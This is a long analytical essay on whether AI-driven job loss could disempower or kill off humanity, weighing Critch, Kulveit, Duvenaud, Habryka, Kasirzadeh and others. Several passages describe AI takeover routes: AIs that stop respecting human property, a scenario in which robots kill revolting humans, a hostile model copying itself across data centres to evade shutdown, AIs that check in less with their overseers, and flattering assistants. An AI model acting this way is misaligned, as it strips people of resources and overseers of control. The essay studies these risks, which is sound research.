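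How much leverage officials gained would depend on the rules for paying people. If everyone received the same amount and no minister could stop an individual's payments, officials would have little to threaten people with. Governments could also give every citizen shares in AI companies, so that people received dividends as owners instead of government benefits. Courts and police would still have to enforce those rights, so people would need a political system that continued to protect their interests.

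Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble in one part of society can spread to the others. Companies can spend their growing profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies spent their own profits for decades. If lobbying loosens the rules, profits grow and can pay for more lobbying. If AI systems also produced most of what people read and watched, and became their friends and advisers, the public might come to favour handing them still more decisions. Voters could ask the state to regulate AI-made culture, but that would give officials power over what voters hear about the government.

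Feedback could also protect people. Voters who have money and a free press can pass laws that preserve both, which helps the next generation of voters do the same. Kulveit and colleagues answer that similar incentives act on every part of society at once. Companies save money by using AI, governments gain military strength and individuals gain convenient help, so the institutions meant to correct the others would weaken too. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how strong these effects would be, so their account can't show whether the harmful feedback would outweigh the protective kind.

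Drago and Laine also point out practical obstacles. Many governments are already deep in debt. A country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that didn't, and countries with successful AI companies would be unlikely to extend the payments to foreigners. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes large past reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Governments have almost never chosen to level incomes on that scale, though none has had an economy in which most voters had lost their livelihoods.

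### Who would hold power instead

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. Once AI does the work, they argue, the financial reason disappears. In their example, parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little incentive to fund schools.

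Work also gives outsiders a way to rise. Investors put large sums into start-up founders because talent is rare, hard to recognise and often impossible to buy. If anyone with enough money could run many copies of the best AI researcher, talented people without money would have little to bargain with. Drago and Laine fear that whoever owned capital when AGI arrived would keep the advantage permanently and pass it on to their children.

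*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even the owners may lose control, as they delegate more and more until AI systems run companies and ministries in ways too fast and complicated for anyone to supervise. Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model with the three-year gap, finds this unconvincing in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to humans, though perhaps to very few. Competition might force an owner to let an AI invest without supervision, but Davidson doesn't see why it would force the owner to give up the profits.

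Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose their power while truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power even though the technical alignment problem has been solved.

His criticism barely weakens premise 3, which concerns people whose work has no value. Most of them don't run countries or AI companies, and they would lose power whether it went to machines or to a few hundred billionaires. The criticism matters more for premise 4a, because a human ruling class would presumably want at least some humans to survive.

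The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that power would become concentrated. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and expects cheap copies of leading AI models to spread ownership widely. He notes that any one person already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that societies hardly ever do this. He also sees no reason to think that AI systems in rival countries would collude against humans.

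Mowshowitz replies that they wouldn't need to. If everyone has a very capable AI, people who insist on making their own decisions fall behind those who let their AI act freely. People could lose control without any AI system intending it. But Mowshowitz also assumes that people who let their AI systems act freely would eventually lose the benefits of ownership, which Davidson disputes.

A formal model from the same year shows how much depends on ownership. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income:

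human economic power = human pay ÷ (human pay + AGI pay).

If people earn 50 and AGI labour earns 50, human economic power is 0.5. If AGI labour grows to earn 950 and people still earn 50, human economic power falls to 0.05. In the model human wages fall as well, and the paper concludes that human economic power collapses completely. This result follows largely from the definition, which doesn't count the 950 as human earnings even though it goes to whoever owns the AGI systems. If every citizen owned an equal share of them, people would be rich and equal, but the measure would still be 0.05. The measure captures workers' bargaining power but leaves out property, votes and force.

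### Votes and pensions

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A majority that had lost its jobs and income would still have that power, and a strong reason to use it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* cites the Free Silver movement of the 1890s as a precedent, when a major technological disruption led Americans to demand redistribution.

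Pensioners seem to show that votes can protect people who don't work. They do no paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. If votes can protect this large minority, they might protect a majority without work even better.

But pensioners live in societies that run on other people's work. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them later, and governments have to keep those workers cooperative. Many pensioners also paid contributions for decades, so a cut looks like a broken promise. If nobody worked, no large group could defend state incomes by striking. Pensioners show that people can keep power without working when the state needs other people's labour. No state has ever been able to do without labour entirely, so we don't know whether votes would be enough to keep people in power in one that could.

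Losing work might also make people less likely to vote. Research by Leo Azzollini, described in the University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study*, found that past job loss lowers the likelihood of voting by 9%, and by 13% in areas with low unemployment. Lanini and Virgillito link the rise in non-voting in Italy between 1983 and 2018 to economic marginalisation. *Does Economic Inequality Depress Electoral Participation?* finds that across 144 elections for American state governors, more unequal states had lower turnout and an electorate skewed further towards the better-off.

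By contrast, *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout* (2011) finds that when wages and employment rise, fewer people vote for governor and about as many vote for president. These effects are too small and inconsistent to suggest that obsolete workers would give up voting. Going by the Oxford figures, unemployment might even discourage voting less in a world without jobs, because it seems to discourage voters most where it is unusual and carries a stigma.

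A more serious worry is that people would keep voting but their votes would decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until elections have little effect on what the state does. Formal power can outlast real power. The British monarch still appoints prime ministers and assents to every new law, but stopped choosing either long ago. However, English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a deposition, so they are poor evidence that people can lose power without noticing.

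Voters would be strongest while jobs were disappearing but people still staffed the army, the courts and the civil service. Barak's argument that a democracy can't leave most of its voters in economic pain is most convincing for that period. Voters could use that time to spread ownership of AI and put automated forces under several independent authorities, so that they might never have to depend on votes alone. If they waited until the state no longer needed them, they would be unable to enforce any rights they asked for.

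### Help from AI

Davidson thinks people would have time to respond, because they would see a gradual loss of power as it happened. Truthful AI advisers could explain where events were heading, and everyone could have an AI system that represented their political interests. He expects agreements to be feasible because they would involve only a few leading states and a fairly small number of large AI companies, and particularly because these parties would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish cheating.

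A "gradual" loss of power may still be fast. Mowshowitz discusses a summary of the argument in which the process takes five to ten years, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Some steps would also be hard to undo. For example, no government can recall a powerful model once a company has published it for anyone to download.

It also matters whom the AI systems obey. A tax office's AI could follow its instructions perfectly and still serve the tax office at the expense of the taxpayer. A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposes corrigible AI, which accepts correction and acts as part of its user, more like a prosthetic leg than a sedan chair that carries the user around. This could keep people in charge of their own affairs, but the commenter admits that corrigibility is still a concept, far from a technical plan. How much a corrigible assistant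 could help its owner against the larger systems of companies and states would also depend on how much the owner could afford to spend running it.

People might not choose truthful advisers anyway. In his best case for the view he is criticising, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' models for customers. The firms compete by selling assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who object use AI less or start fewer companies, and so fall behind. Davidson finds this version more convincing than he expected, but doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of AI systems worked on alignment. Those systems would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would raise the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

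Mowshowitz, who is far more pessimistic, agrees that asking an aligned superintelligence how to prevent disempowerment "could work", although he wouldn't want to rely on it. But under premise 2, people become obsolete before any AI is capable of taking over, so they might have to protect themselves with help from AI weaker than a superintelligence.

### Influence and survival

Premise 3 is most convincing for a country where a few people own the AI systems, machines have replaced soldiers, and the state stopped needing its citizens before they had secured their rights. Most people there would have only as much influence as those in charge allowed. The premise is much less convincing for an established democracy that spreads ownership of AI early and keeps control of its armed forces.

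People could lose their influence without losing their lives. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, better public services and regular elections, in which citizens can no longer change anything important. They would call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. The outcomes Drago and Laine expect by default range from extinction at worst to, at best, a society like a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone without capital can affect the wider world.

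Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive a loss of control for long. He quotes a forecast by the researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away. In between, people's survival would depend on whether those in control, human or machine, kept providing for them, and on whether competition for land, energy and food made that too expensive.

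## Whether people without economic power would die out

The direct reading depends on premise 4a, which is that people who lose their economic value and power will then lose the means to survive. Poor and powerless people have survived through most of history, but Kulveit and colleagues note that even the most abhorrent past societies relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy that relied on machines instead could keep growing even if people starved.

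### How people could go hungry in a rich economy

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways people could reach absolute disempowerment, struggling to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. One is that AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a farmer rents a hectare that feeds ten people for 1,000 dollars a year, which adds 100 dollars a year to each person's food bill. If an AI-run company offers 200,000 dollars a year to cover the hectare with solar panels, the farmer has to match the offer or leave. Matching it would raise the land's share of each food bill to 20,000 dollars a year. The company outbids the farmer because it earns more from the hectare than hungry people can pay, not because it wants to harm anyone.

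Whether people could afford the higher price would depend on where their money came from. A pension fixed in dollars would buy less and less food. Someone who owned shares in the AI-run companies would receive more as the companies grew, and might keep up with prices. A farmer who owned the hectare could rent out half of it and live very well on the other half. Because rising land prices would make landowners rich while tenants starved, much of the dispute over premise 4a is about who would own assets and whether they could keep them.

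Producers could also stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on as they turned to more profitable business with AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect goods that need a lot of resources to become expensive first, and some necessities to become unobtainable later. Entertainment, including superb virtual worlds, might stay abundant even when people didn't have enough to eat, because AI makes thinking cheap but can't make more land.

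This second mechanism seems weaker unless people are already poor. Companies make drugs for diseases that affect only a few thousand patients if somebody pays enough, and cheap machine labour should make it easier to produce small quantities of anything. A million people could probably still buy bread in an economy otherwise devoted to computing if they had plenty of money, but greater numbers wouldn't help people who had none.

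Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this situation to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison fits the loss of control, but it doesn't suggest extinction. Farmers feed cattle because customers want beef, and there are more than a billion cattle in the world. Woodhouse's comparison to species that humans wiped out through indifference better fits people whom nobody needs.

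Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, expects the hardship to come late. In the interview with Wiblin, he described a possibly long period in which almost everything gets cheaper and people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps growing. The danger comes once the economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce, perhaps land or power. This period could also be short, because an economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

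By then, keeping people alive might also look immoral. Duvenaud imagines a commune of 10 to 100 people living on an acre of land. The government, or others in the economy, come to see them as criminally decadent because the same energy and sunshine could run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. He calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and admits he has no conclusive argument that people wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever. He claims that they would be very vulnerable, which is easier to defend than premise 4a.

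*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns of conflict over energy, land and minerals between human and AI economies on one finite planet. But it notes that the AI economy might operate entirely in space, and so not need land on Earth.

### Critch's machine economy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes this route in more detail and gives numerical estimates in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), where he calls it extinction by "industrial dehumanization". He divides the economy in two. The human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight.

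The machine economy could form a closed loop in which mines supply metal to factories, factories build robots and generators, and robots dig the mines and drive the lorries. Once AI ran every industry in the loop, these industries could supply one another indefinitely without human workers or customers. Companies in the loop could grow while farms and hospitals shrank. Critch expects people to die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these.

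*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story in which people die out without anyone intending to kill humanity. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and win legal rights in more and more places. In 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons, and soon produce and buy most of the world's goods. Some countries ban people from owning sufficiently intelligent robots because they regard it as slavery. Humans become a minority of voters as well as customers. Landowners in one region after another find that solar panels pay better than crops, and pollution toxic to humans rises because machines can tolerate it. Some people revolt, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of those left starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

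The outcome in this story depends heavily on the robots' legal rights. If robots remained property, their owners would receive what the robots earned and could buy food with it. But in the story robots are legal persons and no one may own the cleverest ones, so nearly all the people who could have afforded to survive no longer can. The story also assumes that robots will kill humans to keep control, so the unintended economic process ends with machines using force.

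Critch thinks some people would allow this because they would accept machines replacing humanity within our lifetimes, an attitude he calls "successionism". Some successionists might care more about their own projects than about what happens after them. Others might think humanity deserves to die out, or see AI systems as humanity's children. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it, until AI systems replace them too. Making AI obedient would not help, because the systems could be obeying successionists.

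Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. But people may say such things in conversation without being willing to let their own children starve. Even if 10% of people were successionists, Critch would still have to explain why the other 90% would lose. He argues that successionists would gain power by automating industries that other people held back from automating.

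These are the probabilities he gave in October 2024.

| Outcome | Probability | When it becomes unavoidable | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | Mostly before 2030 | Before 2040 in those cases |
| Humans gradually cede the Earth to AGI | A further 50% | Mostly between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 in those cases |
| Humanity survives | 15% | | |

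Critch's 50% applies to all possible futures, including those in which an early loss of control has already killed everyone. Out of every 100 futures, Critch expects humanity to survive that first danger in 65 and later die out in 50 of those. These estimates imply a 77% chance of extinction for a world that has kept its first AGI systems under control. That is remarkably high for a process that would take a decade or more and that people could see happening.

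The figures are Critch's own judgement and don't come from a model. He says a blog post can't convey the years of private forecasting practice behind his view of when AGI will arrive. The figures have also risen a lot. In a discussion of his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world. These categories don't exactly match the later ones, but a forecaster whose estimates can rise this much in under four years probably can't distinguish 50% from 25%.

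Critch co-founded a health care company partly because he thinks that thriving industries that serve humans would lobby to keep humans alive. A reader asked how such industries could keep their influence if people had no economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't. He said that people have to keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, and that patients still have some because they are the final customers for health care.

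### Faster ways to die

Another objection is that the slow process would never finish. A reader of Critch's post argued that AI able to run every industry could also develop technologies that kill everyone quickly and are much easier to attack with than to defend against. Even if people had nominally kept control of AI, somebody would probably use such a technology, deliberately or by accident, long before the farms closed.

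Critch largely agreed about the near term. If everyone is dead by 2035, he thinks an early loss of control is the most likely reason. But his second route includes deaths up to 2050, which leaves time for slower causes. He added that if AI systems escaped control and then forced people out of the economy, he would count the deaths under the first 35%, because people could no longer have prevented them.

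The reply reconciles the two estimates but only partly answers the objection. A longer period gives pollution and hunger more time to kill people, but it also gives everybody more time to release an engineered virus. For starvation to kill the last people in 2045, the fast technologies would have to go unused for 15 years while billions of desperate people competed with machines for land. Critch also includes armed conflict among the causes in his 50%, so part of that figure may cover the quick deaths the reader had in mind, such as those from a war over farmland fought with biological weapons.

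A different reader made the opposite complaint, that people would have too much time. The reader argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction. If AGI existed for many years while humanity declined, those people could use it to work out what was happening and agree on a remedy. Christiano had raised a similar problem in the 2021 discussion. If food and oxygen were running short, shareholders would want to eat and breathe, so he asked why a company's AI that served them faithfully wouldn't put as much effort into securing food as into building factories.

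Critch answered that each company's board would tell its AI to check in less often, because companies that stopped to consult their boards would fall behind. Every board would want the others to slow down, but none would manage to arrange it. Christiano thought an AI that behaved this way was simply misaligned, since alignment research is meant to prevent AIs from taking people's property and leading them to their deaths whenever they aren't checking. Another participant doubted that governments would stand by, since a handful of them could force a slowdown and AI advisers would warn government leaders that they were about to die.

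Critch's mechanism is most plausible while the harm is small or disputed, and becomes less plausible as the people giving the orders begin to go hungry. Coordination can fail even when everyone can see the harm, as it has with climate change, but climate change has not threatened to kill every head of government within a few years.

### Land without wages

Retired people and landlords live without wages, so losing the ability to earn them is not fatal in itself. This is the main point in a long argument under the forum post *In defense of technological unemployment as the main AI concern*. The post argues that existential risk comes from people losing their economic value. On this view, if people stayed competitive at most tasks, AI systems would want to trade with them or enslave them, and would have no reason to murder them or let them starve.

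Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed. Someone who owns land can grow food on it or buy an android to farm it. If the android costs a penny and does everything ten times better than a person, nobody will hire the person, but the land will produce more than before. Habryka argued that as long as everyone respects ownership, machines can't push humanity's output below what people need to survive unless they sell off all their natural resources. Unlike the argument from comparative advantage, this one would hold even if human labour were worth nothing.

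Habryka thinks the danger begins when AI systems stop respecting ownership, which he expects superhuman systems to do. Humans would own almost everything, and many would refuse to sell what the systems tried to buy. Anyone with a huge strategic advantage would find it easier to take things than to buy them, and most large projects on Earth are easier if the builder doesn't have to keep the planet habitable. He sees this as a conflict, and thinks calling it an unemployment problem makes no more sense than calling a war an unemployment problem.

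Critics replied that most people own very little. One said that the poorest 55% of the world's people hold about 1% of its wealth and the poorest 88% hold about 15%. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, also warn that people with little savings when AGI arrives might be unable to support themselves afterwards. Habryka did not dispute that this could be a catastrophe, but he said it wasn't an existential risk, because that would require nearly everyone, including people who own capital, to die or lose all power.

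Other critics asked who would enforce ownership. Police would need AI to keep up with criminals who used it, so a landowner's title would be only as reliable as the AI systems protecting it. This objection is compatible with Habryka's view, since he also thought property would fail once AI stopped respecting it. But it shows that loss of work and loss of property are connected. If a state replaces human police, who own homes themselves, with cheaper machines, the protection of everyone's property will depend on AI alignment.

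People could also lose their land legally. AI systems with votes could outnumber humans and pass a 100% wealth tax. A land tax could be based on what the most profitable user could earn from a site, which for a flat might mean filling it with several hundred server racks. Such a tax would make most homes unaffordable unless their owners also held shares in the companies that wanted the sites. People might also gradually hand over control of their property because AI manages it better, and some of the systems might outlive owners who have no heirs.

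### Why AI might leave people their property

Some writers think that even a superintelligence with no concern for people would have reason not to take everything people have. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) compares such a system to a dictator who taxes subjects instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything stop producing.

In the model, S is what the system gains by seizing everything this year, and s is the smaller amount it can seize in each later year. T is what it could collect every year as a tax, and δ is how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It prefers to tax people if

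δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If seizing everything yields 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, while a tax yields 40 a year, the system taxes people as long as its discount factor, δ, is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects it to be more patient than that, because software has no natural lifespan.

However, the model assumes that the system earns less in later years if it robs people than if it taxes them. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by arguing that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work. But people also take up land and energy. Suppose the system could earn 50 a year by using their land for its own purposes. Taking everything would then bring in 100 now and 50 a year afterwards, while the tax would bring in only 40 a year, so the system would do better to take everything, however patient it was. Economic obsolescence makes this case more likely, because the tax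 shrinks as human work loses value while the land becomes more valuable. Thompson's argument therefore covers people who still produce something worth more than the resources they use, but premise 4a is about people who don't.

A different argument would apply to people who produce nothing. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode, Assadi claims that AI systems that own property would not kill or rob humans, because doing so would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to the AIs. An AI that helped rob obsolete humans might worry that newer models would rob it. The strength of this argument depends on whether AI systems would see theft from humans as a precedent. The episode also discusses a historical case that poses a problem for the argument. British settlers took Tasmania from its Aboriginal inhabitants, most of whom died, and went on enforcing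 property rights among themselves.

### The owners who would survive

If AI systems respected ownership, nobody shared the wealth and everyone without capital starved, billions of people would die, but humanity would not be extinct because the owners of capital would survive. Several participants in the argument over technological unemployment made this point. One expected workers to depend on the charity of a small elite, with the workers' descendants trapped in serfdom, and considered this only slightly better than everyone dying. Another thought that a few people with obedient superintelligent AI could build an enormous civilisation.

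The number of survivors need not be tiny. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* guessed that more than 1% of Americans, or over three million people, could easily live on income from land. Farming now uses about 0.6 hectares for each person alive, so a million people eating as we do today would need about 6,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Delaware. Feeding everybody takes about a third of the world's land, which a growing machine economy might well put to other uses, but feeding only a million people would leave almost all of that land available.

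Survivors could still die out later. A small group of owners would be easier to kill than eight billion people, and they might have too few children to replace themselves. Critch and Tsimerman leave falling birth rates out of their taxonomy because they are concerned with people being killed. If a rich population died out because it slowly stopped having children, its extinction would not support premise 4a, since its members could always afford food.

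### Aristocrats and kings

Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as a warning about what happens to owners who lose their economic importance. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly didn't share in the giant new source of wealth that appeared. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Kings began with absolute power and became figureheads who captured only a small part of the surplus.

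A commenter on a forum summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* drew the opposite lesson from the same history. The commenter argued that aristocrats lost relative power, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because total wealth can grow. Most other people lived better. If AI systems rise in the same way, the commenter thought, humans could likewise keep their property, trade peacefully and prosper while their share of the world shrinks.

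Records of what British peers left when they died give some support to both. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the mean wealth of a peer fell from over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million, in today's money, which still left the average peer a multimillionaire. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (Bond and Morton, 2023) dates the start of the decline to the period between the world wars, later than historians had thought. The Industrial Revolution was more than a century old by then, so it is hard to blame industry itself for the decline. Recorded estates were smaller when inheritance taxes were higher, though Bond and Morton attribute this more to tax avoidance than to families passing on less.

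The commenter has the stronger argument about wealth. Peers who had lost most of their power stayed rich for generations, so they were weaker relative to others but nowhere near starving. Duvenaud is right that aristocrats lost control even though they had owned nearly everything at the start, and voters who had once had no say could eventually tax their estates.

We can learn little about extinction from either use of the example, because the people who displaced the aristocrats were human. Factory owners needed farms, clean water and breathable air as much as aristocrats did, whereas machines would share few of these needs. Aristocrats could also marry into factory owners' families or join their boards. The commenter expected the law to protect people from stronger beings, as it protects each of us from the rest of society. Another reader asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have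 set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

England is also one of the gentler cases. French revolutionaries beheaded their king, and the Bolsheviks shot the Russian tsar and his wife and children. Many French and Russian nobles survived by moving abroad, where foreign governments protected them, but people who lost their property to a worldwide machine economy would have nowhere to go.

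### From poverty to extinction

Premises 1 and 3 could lead to terrible poverty on a large scale. Extinction requires a further premise, that nobody who controls enough land, energy and force to keep a group of people alive will do so, even to save themselves. One human owner with a farm and loyal robots to guard it would make that premise false.

This premise would be true if AI systems stopped respecting human ownership and had no other reason to spare people. They would then kill the employed and the unemployed alike. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats AI that captures all physical capital as a takeover, after which the AI would set human incomes, potentially at zero, and human redistribution policy would no longer matter. Someone who relies on this version of the premise is arguing that humans would lose control of AI, which is different from the direct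 reading.

It would also be true if everyone who still owned anything accepted their own replacement. Critch's successionists might do great damage while gaining power, but a few wealthy people who wanted grandchildren would be enough to prevent extinction, provided the successionists and their machines left them alone.

In the most literal version of this claim, competition becomes so intense that even owners who want to live can't afford to. Christiano's reply to Critch suggests this would happen very slowly, if at all. He considered someone who reinvests 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He roughly estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, leaving them thousands of times richer. The cost of food and shelter would matter to an owner that rich only if competition became violent or AI systems earned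 far better returns than people could get by investing in them.

Obsolescence still makes people less safe, because once nobody needs their work, their lives depend on property, law and the intentions of whoever controls the machines. If these protected even a small minority, obsolescence could at worst lead directly to mass death, but not to human extinction.

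## Whether mass job loss would make a takeover easier or harder

Even if nobody starved for lack of wages, mass job loss could still lead to extinction by leaving society too weak to stop an AI takeover, as in premise 4b. But it might also alarm voters enough to make governments limit AI before it became dangerous.

The risk of a takeover is the probability that somebody builds an AI system that attempts one, multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 50% and 40% without mass job loss, so the risk is 20%. If job loss weakens society, the chance of success might rise to 60%. If it also leads governments to restrict AI, the chance of an attempt might fall to 30%, and the risk would be 18%. If the restrictions came too late to lower the chance of an attempt, the risk would be 30%. Someone can therefore accept that job loss weakens society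 and still expect it to reduce the risk of a takeover.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes in detail how AI could weaken a society. She calls a risk decisive if the catastrophe would be a single abrupt event. Her example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

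An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, none of which threatens civilisation on its own. Each one leaves society a little less able to recover from the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

Harm also spreads differently in the two cases. A superintelligence could reach almost every important system, and each gain in computing power would make it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems damage separate parts of society, and the damage spreads because those parts depend on one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy.

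### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Few new jobs have appeared, because AI systems do their own maintenance and even creative development. Universal basic income has fallen short because of political constraints and companies' resistance to the taxes it would need. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, which attack each other with automated sanctions and digital blockades.

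Other damage has built up alongside the job losses. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications also start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

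The scenario does not require a superintelligence, or even a power-seeking AI system. It also doesn't require most people to be economically obsolete, since about 60% of the old jobs still exist. Job loss is one of several kinds of damage, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The same attack would cut off electricity on three continents even without any job losses.

Unemployment probably matters more after the power fails. A family with savings could get through a month without income, while a family on inadequate benefits would be in trouble within days. People who already felt cheated might also be quicker to riot. Mass unemployment would therefore plausibly make a shock harder to recover from, but much of this effect would disappear if the basic income had worked.

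### Whether the collapse would kill everyone

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that no past civilisation was as interconnected as today's, and points to Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but it killed well under 1% of the population and most economies were growing again within two years, so it is poor evidence that the world could not recover from one. A long blackout could kill enormous numbers of people in cities, but hundreds of millions of people already live without mains electricity, and daily life in some farming villages could change much less.

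Kasirzadeh's argument concerns existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as human extinction. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites research that finds such a collapse possible, though extremely improbable. It also lists economic destabilisation from mass unemployment as a catastrophic risk, a category it defines as allowing eventual recovery.

Kasirzadeh describes small private laboratories using AI to develop deadlier and more infectious pathogens. This is the part of the scenario that could most easily cause extinction. If somebody released such a pathogen during the wars that follow the blackout, it might kill far more people than the blackout. But this danger has little to do with jobs, because a terrorist could release the pathogen just as easily under full employment.

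Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would combine. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to monitor the disruptions. She proposes a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risks that spread between banks. She also calls for central oversight of the most advanced AI and for computer simulations of how the disruptions interact. Her case for monitoring is reasonable, but until someone builds and tests such simulations, nobody can say how close losing 40% of jobs would bring society to collapse.

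### From a weakened society to a takeover

The scenario could be the first stage of a takeover only if AI development continued through it. Blackouts on three continents would shut down data centres, and large wars would interrupt the supply of chips, so a full collapse might delay superintelligence by many years. The argument that mass job loss would make a takeover easier is more convincing if society deteriorates without collapsing, leaving governments poor, distracted and distrusted while AI companies still have electricity and keep training models.

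The story would also need an AI system that tries to take over but that a healthy society could beat. Suppose such a system starts copying itself to data centres around the world, and can only be stopped if every country switches off its large computers for a week. Governments that trusted one another might manage this. But in the 2040 that Kasirzadeh describes, much of the public would think the warning was fake, and each bloc would suspect the other of leaving its machines running.

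In this version, the triggering event is a takeover attempt instead of the cyberattack. Distrust and rivalry would still help the AI more than unemployment would. Mass job loss could worsen both, but propaganda and the split between the blocs could cause them even without job losses.

### Dependence on AI

After job loss on this scale, AI systems would also be doing much of the work that keeps society running, which could make them hard to switch off. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a widely used model is planning a takeover. They could shut it down for a week to investigate if it mostly drafted emails, but if it balanced the power grid and dispatched ambulances, a week without it might kill thousands of people. Officials would probably wait for better evidence, and if the model were planning a takeover, it could use the extra time to prepare.

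People might also forget how to manage without AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this enfeeblement, meaning that people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. An electricity company could keep its old control room and manuals, but if it had trained no new operators for 15 years, few people would know how to use them.

Mass job loss would also leave fewer people in a position to notice a problem or refuse an order, in offices and power stations as well as the army. An accountant who sees a strange payment can ask about it, and a technician can disconnect a machine that is behaving oddly. An AI system in the accountant's job might miss the payment or help to hide it.

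A basic income would not remove the danger, because AI would still be doing the work. A government could instead require power companies and hospitals to keep trained people in reserve and practise running without AI, as airline pilots practise for instrument failure. Companies would be tempted to cut these measures to save money. Essential services might also use many different AI systems from competing companies, so that a hostile system would have to persuade or hack the others before it could threaten to stop all of those services.

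AI companies' profits could make limits on AI harder to pass. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Its groups supported candidates from both American parties. If the AI industry took over most of the country's paid work, it could spend far more on politics.

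Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development have so far struggled to turn their spending into victories. By contrast, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs supporters of AI and data centre regulation, won all six races it spent in.

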